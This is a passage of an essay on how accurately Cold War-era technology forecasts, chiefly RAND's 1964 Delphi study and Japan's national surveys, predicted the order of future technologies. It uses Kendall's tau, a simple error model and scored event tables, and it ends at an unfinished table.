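# How accurately forecasters of the 1960s to 1980s ranked the order of future technologies

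## Who made the forecasts and what they published

Long-range technological forecasting is the practice of estimating, ten to fifty years ahead, which technologies will appear and when. It became a profession in the United States after the Second World War, and by the 1970s governments, companies and universities in Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan had adopted it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, forecasters published long lists of expected developments, including permanent bases on the Moon, power from nuclear fusion and machines that would score above 150 on an IQ test.

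Enough time has passed to check most of those lists against events. One way is to compare each forecast date with the actual date, if the event has happened. Another is to treat the list as a ranking, ignoring the dates and checking whether events happened in the order the forecasters expected. The results can differ, because a panel that put every event twenty years too early may still have the order exactly right.

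### RAND, the Air Force and the bomb

Professional forecasting was first based at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, which grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company shortly after the war. Dayé (2020), in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, traces RAND's interest in forecasting to the atomic bomb, which left military planners with very little past experience that seemed to apply. Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist at Yale, reportedly read about Hiroshima in the newspaper and said that everything he had written was obsolete. Statistical extrapolation was the established scientific method, but data were scarce, and extrapolation is unreliable when trends break suddenly. RAND did have experts, however. In 1948 its researchers studied how well experts predict, and in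 1951 they tried out a procedure for drawing estimates from a group of experts, which they called Delphi.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds without learning who gave which answer, and before each new round the organisers show them a summary of the group's earlier answers. In the first such study, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) first described the procedure in a journal twelve years later, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

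Norman Dalkey later explained the design in a paper for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of a symposium at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in October 1967. He argued that the most talkative members of a committee tend to sway the group, although talking a lot has no significant connection with knowing a lot. He added that much of the discussion is irrelevant and that members put too much value on reaching agreement. In the design he described, anonymity prevents talkative members from dominating, and the organisers write summaries that leave out irrelevant material. They report the median (the middle answer) as the group's view, so members do not have to agree.

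The symposium's speakers, who give some idea of who the forecasters were by then, came from RAND, the aerospace companies TRW and Lockheed, the Census Bureau and the Navy. Olaf Helmer, Dalkey's co-author, wrote enthusiastically in *Analysis of the Future* (1967) that planners had begun to look much further ahead and were giving up "haphazard intuitive gambles" for careful analysis. His account was partly promotional, since he co-founded a forecasting organisation, the Institute for the Future, the following year. Dalkey was more careful, and told the Air Force Office of Scientific Research symposium that he knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

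Herman Kahn, a physicist who had become famous at RAND for writing about nuclear war, left to set up the Hudson Institute, RAND's best-known rival in forecasting, in 1961. He and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. They drew up lists of innovations themselves and sorted them by how likely each one was before the end of the century, rather than taking medians from anonymous rounds of questionnaires.

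### One forecast, round by round

Later Delphi studies copied a civilian one, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them filled in at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. On average 14.5 came back per panel per round, so a typical date in the study rests on about fifteen people's opinions.

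The first questionnaire asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items, one of which was chemical control over heredity.

In the second round, each expert divided 100 percentage points among a series of time intervals, according to how likely the item was to come about in each. From these figures, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened. The middle year, called the *median date*, was 1993. A quarter of the panel had given a year before 1982 and another quarter a year after 2033. The span between those two years, called the *quartile range*, holds the middle half of the answers and measures how much the panel disagreed. Here it was 51 years.

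Gordon and Helmer thought the panel agreed closely enough on ten of the 49 items to stop asking about them. One was reliable weather forecasts, with a median of 1975 and a quartile range of 1972 to 1988. They sent the heredity item back for a third round, reworded more precisely to refer to correcting hereditary defects. They told the panelists that they agreed this would happen but disagreed about when, and required anyone whose year fell outside a stated span to explain why. The median moved to 2000 and the quartile range narrowed to 1989 to 2015.

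In the fourth round, the panel read a minority's argument that the technique would take longer or never come. The minority reasoned that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo while it was out of reach in the womb, and so would first need a way to grow a foetus outside the body. The rest of the panel mostly kept their estimates, and the final median was again 2000, with a quartile range of 1990–2010.

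Gordon and Helmer followed a second item, the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs that alter personality, through the same rounds.

| Round | Control of hereditary defects: median (quartile range) | Personality-changing drugs: median (quartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

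In the second round, the panel put the drugs 57 years after the control of hereditary defects. In the third round the two tied, and in the fourth the drugs came 17 years earlier. The panel had reversed the order within a few months, probably not because anyone had learned much about either event. Between rounds, some panel members had dropped out, others had joined, and Gordon and Helmer had reworded the questions. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, and were even less sure what had moved the medians. This pair is a reason to doubt that a forecast order is more reliable than a forecast date.

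The narrowing of a panel's answers is weak evidence that the panel is getting closer to the truth. Dalkey described a trial in which 23 people answered 20 almanac questions, saw a summary of the group's replies and answered again. Eleven others reconsidered their answers without feedback. On all but two of the questions the two groups converged about equally, and the group without feedback ended up just as accurate. Most of the change seems to have come from reconsidering the questions. For long-range forecasts, which had no answers to check against, Dalkey could report only that opinions converge.

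Dayé similarly complains that the dates in the 1964 study drew their credibility from the standing of the people who gave them, with no body of evidence behind them. Only the dissenters had to give reasons. The harshest criticism came from inside RAND, where Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and wanted to replace it with properly designed questionnaires. RAND noted in the preface that other organisations had by then published hundreds of Delphi studies.

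### Japan's national surveys

The largest of these came from Japan. Its Science and Technology Agency published a report on the coming century in 1960, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. The agency then adopted the Delphi method from the United States, began work on a national survey in 1969 and published the results in 1971. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, says the motive was to catch up. Industry did most of Japan's research, officials thought that science and technology lacked a strategy, and a survey of experts was a way to agree on priorities without open conflict. Forecasting fell out of favour in most other countries after the oil shock of the 1970s, which forecasters had not foreseen, but Japan continued to repeat its survey about every five years.

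The Japanese surveys were much larger than RAND's. *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), from the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), reports that the 1971 survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. Two decades later the fifth survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents, who answered the questionnaire twice and looked thirty years ahead. The size of the surveys does not help much in ranking the topics, though. Respondents to the fifth survey placed 80 per cent of its topics between 2001 and 2010, so the order of more than 900 events depends on differences of a year or two, or none.

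Cuhls objects to grading such surveys as predictions. If a government changes its priorities and drops a topic, the survey may have done its job, yet the topic will count as a miss. A survey can also promote the technologies it covers. Cuhls gives the example of Japanese ministries, which used the Delphi results in 1972 to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. This warning is fair, and it applies to rankings as well as dates, because official backing can move one technology ahead of others that experts had expected sooner. But it is hardly a reason to leave the forecasts unchecked. Gordon and Helmer also said that they were mapping possible futures, yet they wrote in a sketch of 1984 that a permanent lunar base "will have been established".

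### Three kinds of published forecast

The evidence comes in three forms. American and Japanese Delphi studies give a median date for each event and usually a quartile range. Think-tank lists like Kahn and Wiener's grade events by their likelihood within a fixed period and mostly omit dates. In surveys of researchers, specialists in a single field estimate when machines or methods will reach a named capability. In artificial intelligence, these surveys go back to 1972, when Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, questioned British and American computer scientists. Specialists know their own field better than a mixed panel does, but their answers cannot be used to tell whether that field will advance faster or slower than spaceflight or medicine.

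These forecasts address different questions. A forecaster can say whether a technology will arrive, when it will arrive, or what it will come before and after, and can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Gordon and Helmer distinguished the first two, noting, for example, that the space panel disagreed about when people would make rocket propellant on the Moon but not about whether they would. A median date can hide disagreement about whether an event will happen at all. The science panel's median for a direct link between the human brain and a computer was 2020, but the upper end of its quartile range was "never", which means that at least a quarter of the panel did not expect the event to happen.

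Nobody asked the panels to rank technologies by order of arrival. Gordon and Helmer sorted each chart by median date, apparently for convenience of layout, and the control of hereditary defects came nineteenth of 31 breakthroughs. They made a separate chart for each panel, so to see whether the experts expected fusion power before a permanent lunar base, a reader has to compare a date from the science chart with one from the space chart. The Japanese reports came a little closer to giving an order. NISTEP added a chronological table to the fifth survey as an appendix, and the sample chart in its *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) runs from the earliest topic to the latest. Kahn and Wiener graded developments by how likely they were by 2000, so a reader has to infer the order by assuming that the very likely ones will come before the unlikely ones.

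Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study gives medians and quartiles for each event. These do not show how many panel members had any given pair of events in the printed order, so that order should be read with some care. The quartile range for an event was on average about as long as the time until the event. An event with a median of 2000 had a typical range of 1988 to 2024, and by the same rule an event with a median of 1990 would have a range of about 1981 to 2007. The two ranges overlap for most of two decades, but this does not show that the panel disagreed about which event would come first, because two experts who differ by twenty years on every date can agree completely about the sequence.

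A ministry or an army with a limited budget has to decide what to prepare for first. For that purpose, it may be enough to know that one technology will come well before another, even if both dates are unreliable. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, argues that a long-term forecast will often be inaccurate but is still useful if it helps planners distinguish the uncertainty that nobody can remove from the uncertainty they can avoid.

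Gordon and Helmer's science panel expected factories to make synthetic protein commercially within forty years, and large-scale ocean farming to begin early in the twenty-first century. Their automation panel did not expect an effective worldwide system for distributing such goods until later in that century. From these forecasts, Gordon and Helmer warned of an "ominous gap" in which the world could produce enough food but many people would still go without. The warning would still hold if every date slipped by twenty years, as long as the food came before the means of distributing it.

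## How to score a ranking, and when order should beat dates

To score a ranking, a judge compares the events two at a time. A pair is concordant if its events happened in the forecast order and discordant if they happened in the reverse order. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of scorable pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, recommended the coefficient as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. A tau of 0.5, for example, means that three-quarters of the pairs were in the forecast order and a quarter were in the reverse order, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

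Suppose that a panel met in 1970 and dated six events, and that a judge looked up what had happened by December 2026.

| Event | Forecast year | Actual year | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1975 | 1984 | 9 |
| B | 1980 | 2001 | 21 |
| C | 1985 | 1992 | 7 |
| D | 1995 | not yet | at least 31 |
| E | 2000 | 2012 | 12 |
| F | 2010 | not yet | at least 16 |

Six events make 15 pairs. A came first both in the forecast and in fact, so its five pairs are all concordant. The panel put B before C, but B arrived nine years after C, so that pair is discordant. The pairs that B and C form with D, E and F are all concordant. The panel put D before E, but only E has happened, so that pair is discordant. E and F are concordant. Neither D nor F has happened, so that pair can't be scored. That leaves 12 concordant and 2 discordant pairs, and tau is 10/14, or 0.71. The panel missed every date by at least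 seven years but put six in seven of the scored pairs in the right order.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because the list is short. Kendall worked out how often chance would produce a given score by comparing one ranking with every possible ranking of the same events. Six events have 720 possible orders. If D eventually arrives before F, the full list will contain two discordant pairs, and 20 of the 720 orders, or one in 36, do at least that well. If F arrives first, there will be three discordant pairs, and 49 orders, or about one in 15, do at least that well. Chance produces high scores much less often on longer lists. For 31 events, the length of the science panel's list in the 1964 RAND study, a random order would score above 0.25 only about one time in forty.

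The 14 pairs are also not independent evidence. Each event appears in up to five of them, so one badly misplaced event can put five pairs in the wrong order.

### Events that have not happened

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends with some patients still alive. To test whether a model ranks patients correctly by risk, they count only the pairs in which they know who died first. They exclude a pair if both patients were alive when last seen, as *Towards Filling the Gaps around Recurrent Events in High-Dimensional Framework* (2022) explains. They also exclude a pair if they lost touch with one patient before the other died. In a worked example in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), three of five patients died and two left the study at different times, and only 6 of the 10 pairs count.

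Lists of technologies are simpler to score because the judge stops tracking every event on the same day. If only one of two events has happened by then, it came first, however long the other takes. The judge leaves out only the pairs in which neither has happened.

Dropping pairs in which neither technology has arrived can bias the score. The medical version is biased when researchers do not know the dates of death of many patients, according to *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees* (2024). In a list of 20 technologies of which 10 have arrived, 45 pairs consist of two that have arrived, 100 pair one that has arrived with one that has not, and the other 45 are dropped. More than two-thirds of the scorable pairs therefore test only whether the panel ranked the technologies that arrived ahead of those that did not. Such pairs tend to be far apart on the list and easier to order correctly, so tau is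 probably too generous when many technologies have not yet arrived.

Statisticians have corrections for this, but they suit patients better than technologies. One gives extra weight to the late deaths that researchers observed, to make up for similar deaths they missed. That works because patients leave a study at different times. When observation of every event stops in December 2026, there are no later arrivals to weight. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) describes another method, used in the software package SurvivalEVAL, which estimates each missing date from the survival times of other patients and gives the affected pairs partial weight. Nobody has a comparable record for lunar bases, so filling in a date would mean grading the old forecast partly against a new one.

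Panels often gave two events the same median date. A common convention in medicine scores a tie as half right, which increases the total number of pairs without changing the difference between concordant and discordant pairs. The panels did not set out to rank anything, so it seems fairer to treat a tie as no forecast of the order and leave the pair out.

### Errors that spoil dates and errors that spoil rankings

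A simple model shows when a ranking can survive bad dates. Let the waiting time for an event be the number of years from the forecast to its arrival. Then:

log (true wait) = log (forecast wait) + common delay + field delay + event error

The common delay is the same for every event on the list. The field delay is the same for every event in one field, such as spaceflight. The event error applies to only one event. All three can be negative when events arrive early.

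The model uses logarithms because long-range forecasters tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of years. Their disagreements also grow in proportion to the wait. In Gordon and Helmer's panels, the quartile range typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the wait until the median date. Other kinds of numerical estimates behave similarly. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) asked students questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of ten thousand, and the logarithms of the answers formed roughly a bell curve. Dalkey measured each group's error as the logarithm of the ratio between its median answer and the truth, which is how the model measures a forecaster's error. Estimating the number of telephones is different from forecasting a date, so this evidence supports the model only by analogy.

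If every technology takes longer than forecast by the same factor, the dates are wrong but the order is right. For example, if everything takes twice as long as forecast, events that a 1964 panel expected in 1974, 1984 and 2000 arrive in 1984, 2004 and 2036. The dates are off by 10, 20 and 36 years, but tau is 1 because doubling every wait doesn't change the order. A panel might make this error because it underestimates how long development takes in general, or because a depression delays research of every kind.

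A delay shared by a whole field can put its events out of order only with events in other fields. Suppose a panel expects three advances in spaceflight after 10, 20 and 30 years, and three in computing after 15, 25 and 40. The computing advances arrive on schedule, but those in spaceflight take three times as long as forecast, arriving after 30, 60 and 90 years. All six pairs within a single field are concordant, while five of the nine pairs that mix the fields are discordant. The ranking within each field is therefore perfect, though tau for the combined list is 0.33.

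An event error comes from something specific to one technology, such as a material that keeps cracking or a law that bans the product, and it can reverse the order of any pair. Rankings should therefore be more reliable than dates when most of the error is common to the whole list and the events are far apart. If the errors are mostly specific to single events, the order is not much more reliable than the dates.

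### A worked example

One way to estimate the size of the forecasters' errors is from the disagreement within the 1964 panels. With quartiles at two-thirds and five-thirds of the median wait, the upper quartile is 2.5 times the lower one, and the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. The middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard deviations, so if the logarithms follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (the log spread) is 0.92/1.35, or about 0.68.

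Suppose forecast errors are that large, and take two events forecast for 20 and 30 years ahead. The second wait is 1.5 times the first, a difference of 0.41 in logarithms. If the two errors are independent, the difference between them has a spread of 0.68 × √2, or 0.96. The forecast gap is therefore 0.42 standard deviations, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the events have a 66 per cent chance of arriving in the forecast order.

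If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of their variance is shared and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. The difference then has a spread of only 0.68, and the chance that the events happen in the forecast order rises to 72 per cent. In general, that chance is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below log (later wait / earlier wait) / (*s* × √(2 − 2*r*)), where *s* is the log spread of each error and *r* is the correlation between them.

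| Forecast waits | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 years | 54% | 56% |
| 20 and 30 years | 66% | 72% |
| 40 and 50 years | 59% | 63% |
| 20 and 40 years | 76% | 85% |
| 20 and 60 years | 87% | 95% |

A ten-year gap between two forecast dates is weaker evidence of which event will come first when both are far away. If the dates are only two years apart, the accuracy of the predicted order is close to chance, even though the two forecasts share half of their error.

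Dates do much worse under the same assumptions. An event forecast for 20 years ahead would arrive within five years of its date 29 per cent of the time, and one forecast for 60 years ahead 10 per cent. The comparison slightly favours rankings, because a coin toss would order half of the pairs correctly.

The correlation between the forecast errors for two events depends on whether the events belong to the same field. If the common delay, the field delay and the event error each supply a third of the variance, the correlation is two-thirds for events in the same field and one-third for events in different fields. The events forecast for 20 and 30 years ahead would then arrive in the forecast order 77 per cent of the time if they were in the same field and 70 per cent of the time if they were not.

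These figures are only illustrations, because the spread of 0.68 measures how much the panellists disagreed, not how wrong they were. It may understate their error. Dalkey found that his groups missed the truth by more than they would have if the members' answers had scattered randomly around it, so the members shared some mistakes. When they saw the group's answers and tried again, their disagreement shrank more than their error did.

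Gordon and Helmer's panels had been through the same process. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths of the original. Undoing that shrinkage would raise the log spread to roughly 1.1. With independent errors, the chance that two events happen in the forecast order would then fall to 60 per cent for forecasts of 20 and 30 years, and to 76 per cent for 20 and 60.

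The panellists' own confidence implies smaller errors. Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels for the year by which each member thought an event had an even chance of happening, and the year by which they were 90 per cent sure of it. The wait until the 90 per cent year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the even-chance year. That corresponds to a log spread of 0.46, which gives probabilities of 73 and 95 per cent for the same two pairs. But the panellists disagreed with one another by more than their stated uncertainty, so they were probably overconfident, and the earlier, lower probabilities deserve more weight.

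If every expert on a panel is ten years too optimistic about fusion and about nothing else, the panel agrees perfectly but can still put fusion in the wrong place in the ranking. This shared mistake is an event error, not a common delay. Only a mistake that shifts all the events alike leaves the ranking intact. The panel's answers can't show how much of its error is of that kind, because that depends on what happened afterwards, so the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption.

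### What can inflate or distort a score

Some pairs cannot come out in the wrong order because the events are nested. Gordon and Helmer's space panel dated a crewed lunar landing, a temporary lunar base for two men, a permanent base for ten, and regular commercial traffic to a lunar colony. Nobody can live on the Moon without first landing there, so the three pairs that include the landing are concordant by logic alone. The automation panel's pair of simple and sophisticated teaching machines is almost as certain to be concordant.

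A few nested events can noticeably raise a score. Nine events make 36 pairs, and if four of the nine form a chain in which each depends on the one before, six pairs are right automatically. If the other 30 split evenly, as expected by chance, there would be 21 concordant and 15 discordant pairs, giving a tau of 0.17 without any foresight. The remedy is to leave such pairs out, or at least to report the score with and without them.

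Vague wording causes a different problem. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that some asked for the date of something bound to develop gradually. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives several examples from the 1964 study. One is a central data storage facility with "wide access", which the panel expected between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

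The date a judge chooses for a vague event affects every pair in the ranking that includes that event. Suppose B in the invented list above is vague, and 1988, 2001 and 2015 are all defensible dates for it. Choosing 1988 puts B ahead of C and raises tau from 0.71 to 0.86. Choosing 2015 puts B behind both C and E and lowers tau to 0.57. A judge who already knows the forecast can easily pick the date that favors it, perhaps without noticing.

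Muehlhauser points out that a judge can still score a vague forecast if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, and this happens more often with ranked pairs than with dates, because a pair needs only an order. He asks, for instance, what accuracy would make weather forecasts "reliable". Any sensible answer puts reliable forecasts before a permanent lunar base, which does not exist. A judge can therefore keep the pairs that get the same verdict under every reasonable reading and discard the rest.

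The choice of events can also make a forecaster look good. Muehlhauser notes that one way to make many correct forecasts is to make only easy ones. The 1964 lists were filtered in a similar way. The weapons panel proposed 58 developments, and Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 of them because most members thought them infeasible or ineffective. The space panel's list also included pairs that took no expertise to order. It began with orbital rendezvous, which was already on the timetable of the American and Soviet space programmes, and went on to an anti-gravity drive and a voyage of several generations to other solar systems.

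The rule for unrealised events makes this worse. If ten far-fetched events that have not happened were added to the end of the invented list, each would form a concordant pair with each of the four events that have happened, and its pairs with other unrealised events would not be scored. The panel would gain 40 concordant pairs, and tau would rise from 0.71 to 0.93. One defence is to score only pairs that were close together in the forecast. The original list has four scorable pairs in which the later wait was less than twice the earlier one: B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and F. Two are concordant and two discordant, so the panel's tau is 0 on the comparisons that called for judgement.

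Even a score free of these faults needs a baseline. Zero, the score expected from a random order, is too low, because anyone who read a newspaper in 1964 would have ranked the events better than chance. Muehlhauser suggests a naive baseline, such as a poll of broadly educated people at the time, and complains that old forecasting exercises rarely include one.

The closest thing to such a baseline for the 1964 study comes from Sackman, the RAND critic of Delphi. He asked graduate students in a course on computers and society to rank the panels' automation and science events in the order they expected them to happen, then compared each student's order with the experts'. Over several years, in classes of about a dozen, the median Spearman correlation was about 0.70 for both lists. That corresponds to a tau of about 0.5, so a typical student agreed with the experts on the order of roughly three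 out of four pairs of events.

Sackman did not present this as a proper experiment. The students made their rankings some six years after the panels, which gave them an advantage, and he did not put the items in random order. If the students saw the items as Gordon and Helmer printed them, sorted by median date, that order produced some of the agreement. The correlation also measures agreement with the experts, not with what happened, so it doesn't show whether the students' rankings were more or less accurate than the panels'.

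Other comparisons that Sackman collected, though, also found little difference between better-informed and less-informed forecasters. In a 1950 study, 26 people ranging from senior professionals to laymen forecast 152 social and technological events. The better-informed half were right 56 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, a difference that could be luck. In 1972, a Bell Canada study asked 25 housewives and 26 experts about the future of communications in the home and found remarkably few differences between their answers.

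We can't collect the missing baseline now, because anyone ranking the 1964 events in 2026 would know that people have walked on the Moon and that nobody lives there. So if a panel's ranking scores 0.5, we can tell whether a random ranking could have scored as well, but not how much of the score came from expertise.

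## The RAND Delphi study of 1964, scored as a ranking

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study is convenient to score first because it lists each panel's events in order of median date, and more than sixty years have since passed. The science panel dated 31 breakthroughs, the automation panel 25 developments and the space panel 48. The weapons panel dated 32, but military secrecy makes many of them hard to check. Gordon and Helmer also asked that panel for separate dates under a crash programme.

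### The people behind the order

Of the 82 respondents, 35 worked for RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it. Twenty were engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians or logicians, 12 economists and five writers. The respondents who agreed to be named included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, but its membership changed a lot between rounds. Twenty-three people answered the science panel's last questionnaire and 19 answered the automation panel's, though few of them had answered all the earlier ones. Only 8 per cent of those who ever took part in the science panel answered all four questionnaires, and 47 per cent answered just one. In the automation panel the figures were 15 and 42 per cent. Gordon and Helmer had no doubt that so many substitutions hindered agreement. The final order of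 each list therefore reflects the views of whoever replied in the last relevant round.

Half of the science panel's median dates lay more than about 25 years in the future, compared with about 20 years for the automation and space panels. The space panel's dates bunched at the two ends, with many events expected within a decade and about as many over fifty years away, which makes them easier to rank than events with evenly spread dates.

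Uncertainty generally grew in step with an event's distance in time, but the near-term space events had very narrow quartile ranges. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetables of the space programmes. By the reasoning of the previous section, the panels' order should be most reliable for pairs of one near and one distant event, and least reliable among distant events.

### The science panel

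Twelve of the 31 events on the list can be dated with fair confidence, so only those can be scored. The first two don't qualify because they already existed. American doctors could prescribe the contraceptive pill from 1960, and people in Kuwait already drank desalinated sea water. Others, such as reliable weather forecasts, came so gradually that any date would be arbitrary.

Gordon and Helmer's text gives the median for some events. For the rest, each median must lie between those of the events just above and below it in the sorted list. The last column gives the first clear example of each event.

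| Rank | Event | Forecast median | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1971: Toray starts commercial production of carbon fibre |
| 4 | Automated language translators | 1971–75 | 1997: free Babel Fish service on the web |
| 5 | New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–75 | 1967: first human heart transplant |
| 9 | Implanted artificial organs of plastic and electronics | 1975–83 | 1982: Jarvik-7 artificial heart |
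| 11 | Lasers at X-ray wavelengths | 1983–86 | 1984: Livermore laboratory |
| 12 | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | not yet |
| 13 | Primitive artificial life, at least self-replicating molecules | 1986–90 | 1986: Günter von Kiedrowski's self-copying DNA fragment |
| 15 | Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | not yet |
| 16 | Commercial synthetic protein for food | 1990–94 | 1985: Quorn on sale in Britain |
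| 18 | General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | not yet |
| 19 | Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 2000: gene therapy restores immunity in French infants |
| 20 | Ocean farming supplies a fifth of the world's food | about 2000 | not yet |

The twelve events make 66 pairs, and in six of those neither event has happened. The forecasts had 47 of the other 60 pairs in the right order and 13 in the wrong order, so tau is 34/60, or 0.57. If the unrealised events count as tied for last place, a random order would score at least that high about once in a hundred tries.

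Two kinds of error account for 11 of the 13 discordant pairs. The panel ranked the translators ahead of five events that preceded them. It also ranked fusion power, weather control and general immunisation ahead of events that have already happened. For example, it expected fusion before self-replicating molecules, synthetic protein and the correction of genes, all of which came first.

The arrival dates are debatable, but none of the alternatives below changes tau much on its own. The US Air Force was using the Systran program to translate Russian by 1970, and counting that as the arrival of automated translation raises tau to 0.67. Counting only the fluent neural translation of 2016 lowers it to 0.53. For artificial life, Gordon and Helmer first asked about a primitive form, then added that self-replicating molecules would be enough. Requiring a cell run by a synthetic genome, first made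 in 2010, leaves tau at 0.57, because one pair becomes concordant and another discordant.

The pattern of errors matters more than the score. Under the previous section's model, if most of the error is a common delay, the dates slip but the order holds. The errors in the science list don't fit this pattern. Seven of the eight events that happened did so within nine years of the forecast, some of them early. The three failures in the middle of the list have much larger errors. In 1964 the panel's median forecast put fusion power 22 years away, but 62 years later nobody sells electricity from it. Because errors like these affect single events, they distort the ranking as well as the dates.

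In the third round, Gordon and Helmer told the members that the panel agreed fusion, weather control and general immunisation would all occur and disagreed only about when. The members had more doubts about whether some other events, such as the control of gravity, would ever happen, and those went to the bottom of the list. So the panel did separate plausible developments from fantastic ones, but it did not foresee that three developments it thought certain would prove much harder than the rest.

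### The automation panel

The same procedure gives twelve events from the automation list. Some of the omitted items are too vague to date, such as education as a respectable leisure pastime. Others, such as the use of computers to interpret medical symptoms, have come into use gradually since the 1970s.

| Rank | Event | Forecast median | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1975: US en-route centres finish computerising |
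| 3 | Direct link from shops to banks for credit checks and payments | 1974–79 | 1979: Visa's electronic shop terminals |
| 9 | Automated searching of legal information | 1974–79 | 1973: Lexis |
| 10 | Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | 2016: Google's neural translation |
| 11 | Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | 1981: driverless Port Liner in Kobe |
| 18 | Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 2023: ChatGPT, on verbal questions |
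| 19 | Universal language evolved from automated communication | 1990–2000 | not yet |
| 20 | Legislation by automated plebiscite | 1990–2010 | not yet |
| 21 | Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020: Waymo's driverless taxis open to the public |
| 22 | Newspapers sent to the home and printed there | 1990–2010 | 1996: *The New York Times* on the web |
| 24 | International guarantee of a minimum income or its equivalent | after 2010 | not yet |
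| 25 | Centralised wiretapping | after 2010 | 2001: mass interception by the US National Security Agency |

Three of the 66 pairs cannot be scored. Of the remaining 63, the panel put 46 in the right order and 17 in the wrong order, which gives a tau of 0.46. A random order would do as well about one time in forty. The panel's order matched the order of events roughly as closely as the order chosen by Sackman's students had matched the order chosen by the panels.

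Six of the 17 discordant pairs arose because the panel ranked grammatical translation, the IQ machine and self-driving cars ahead of newspapers printed at home and centralised wiretapping. The first three require a machine to make sense of language or of a street, while the other two mainly require networks to move and store data. The network technologies arrived much earlier.

Several of these judgements are open to dispute. Dropping the centralised wiretapping item, on the grounds that the NSA's programme does not qualify, raises tau to 0.58. Marking item 21 as unrealised, because nobody has built an automated highway, gives 0.53. ChatGPT's 2023 result covered only verbal questions, whereas the panel's wording also allowed for diagrams, but moving the date to any year up to 2026 would not change how any pair is scored.

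### The space panel

Most of the famous items on the space list form two nested chains, one leading to bases on the Moon and the other to Mars. The score can exclude nested pairs by using one event from each chain, the permanent lunar base and the landing on Mars, along with nine others.

Seven of the eleven have happened. In forecast order, they are a Soviet rendezvous in orbit (1967), an American one (1965), a global system of communication satellites (1969), laser communication in space (2001), a reusable spacecraft that can manoeuvre in orbit (the Space Shuttle, 1981), a probe leaving the solar system (Voyager 1, 2012) and a Pluto fly-by (New Horizons, 2015). Of the other four, the panel placed propulsion by a nuclear reactor between the laser link and the Shuttle, the permanent lunar base and the landing on Mars between the Shuttle and the probe, and commercial ballistic transport around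 the Earth between the probe and the Pluto fly-by.

Of 49 scorable pairs, 39 are concordant, so tau is 0.59. The list doesn't specify whether its "Pluto fly-by" is crewed, but Gordon and Helmer wrote of "manned fly-bys past Pluto" in their sketch of the year 2100. If the panel meant a crewed flight, the event has not happened and tau rises to 0.73.

In eight of the ten discordant pairs, the panel ranked a more ambitious project that never flew ahead of a machine that did. It expected nuclear engines, a lunar base and a Mars landing before the first probe left the solar system. Those three projects depended on governments continuing to spend at the rate of the early 1960s, while Voyager 1 only had to keep flying. The panel also put the Soviet Union just ahead of the United States for both a rendezvous in orbit and a crewed flight around the Moon. American crews were first at both, and no Soviet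 crew ever flew around the Moon.

### Near and distant events

The three scores are similar, at 0.57, 0.46 and 0.59. Splitting the pairs by how far ahead the panel placed the events, with the dividing line at about twenty years, reveals the same weakness in all three. In the science list, that line falls just before fusion power.

| Pairs in the forecast order | Science | Automation | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
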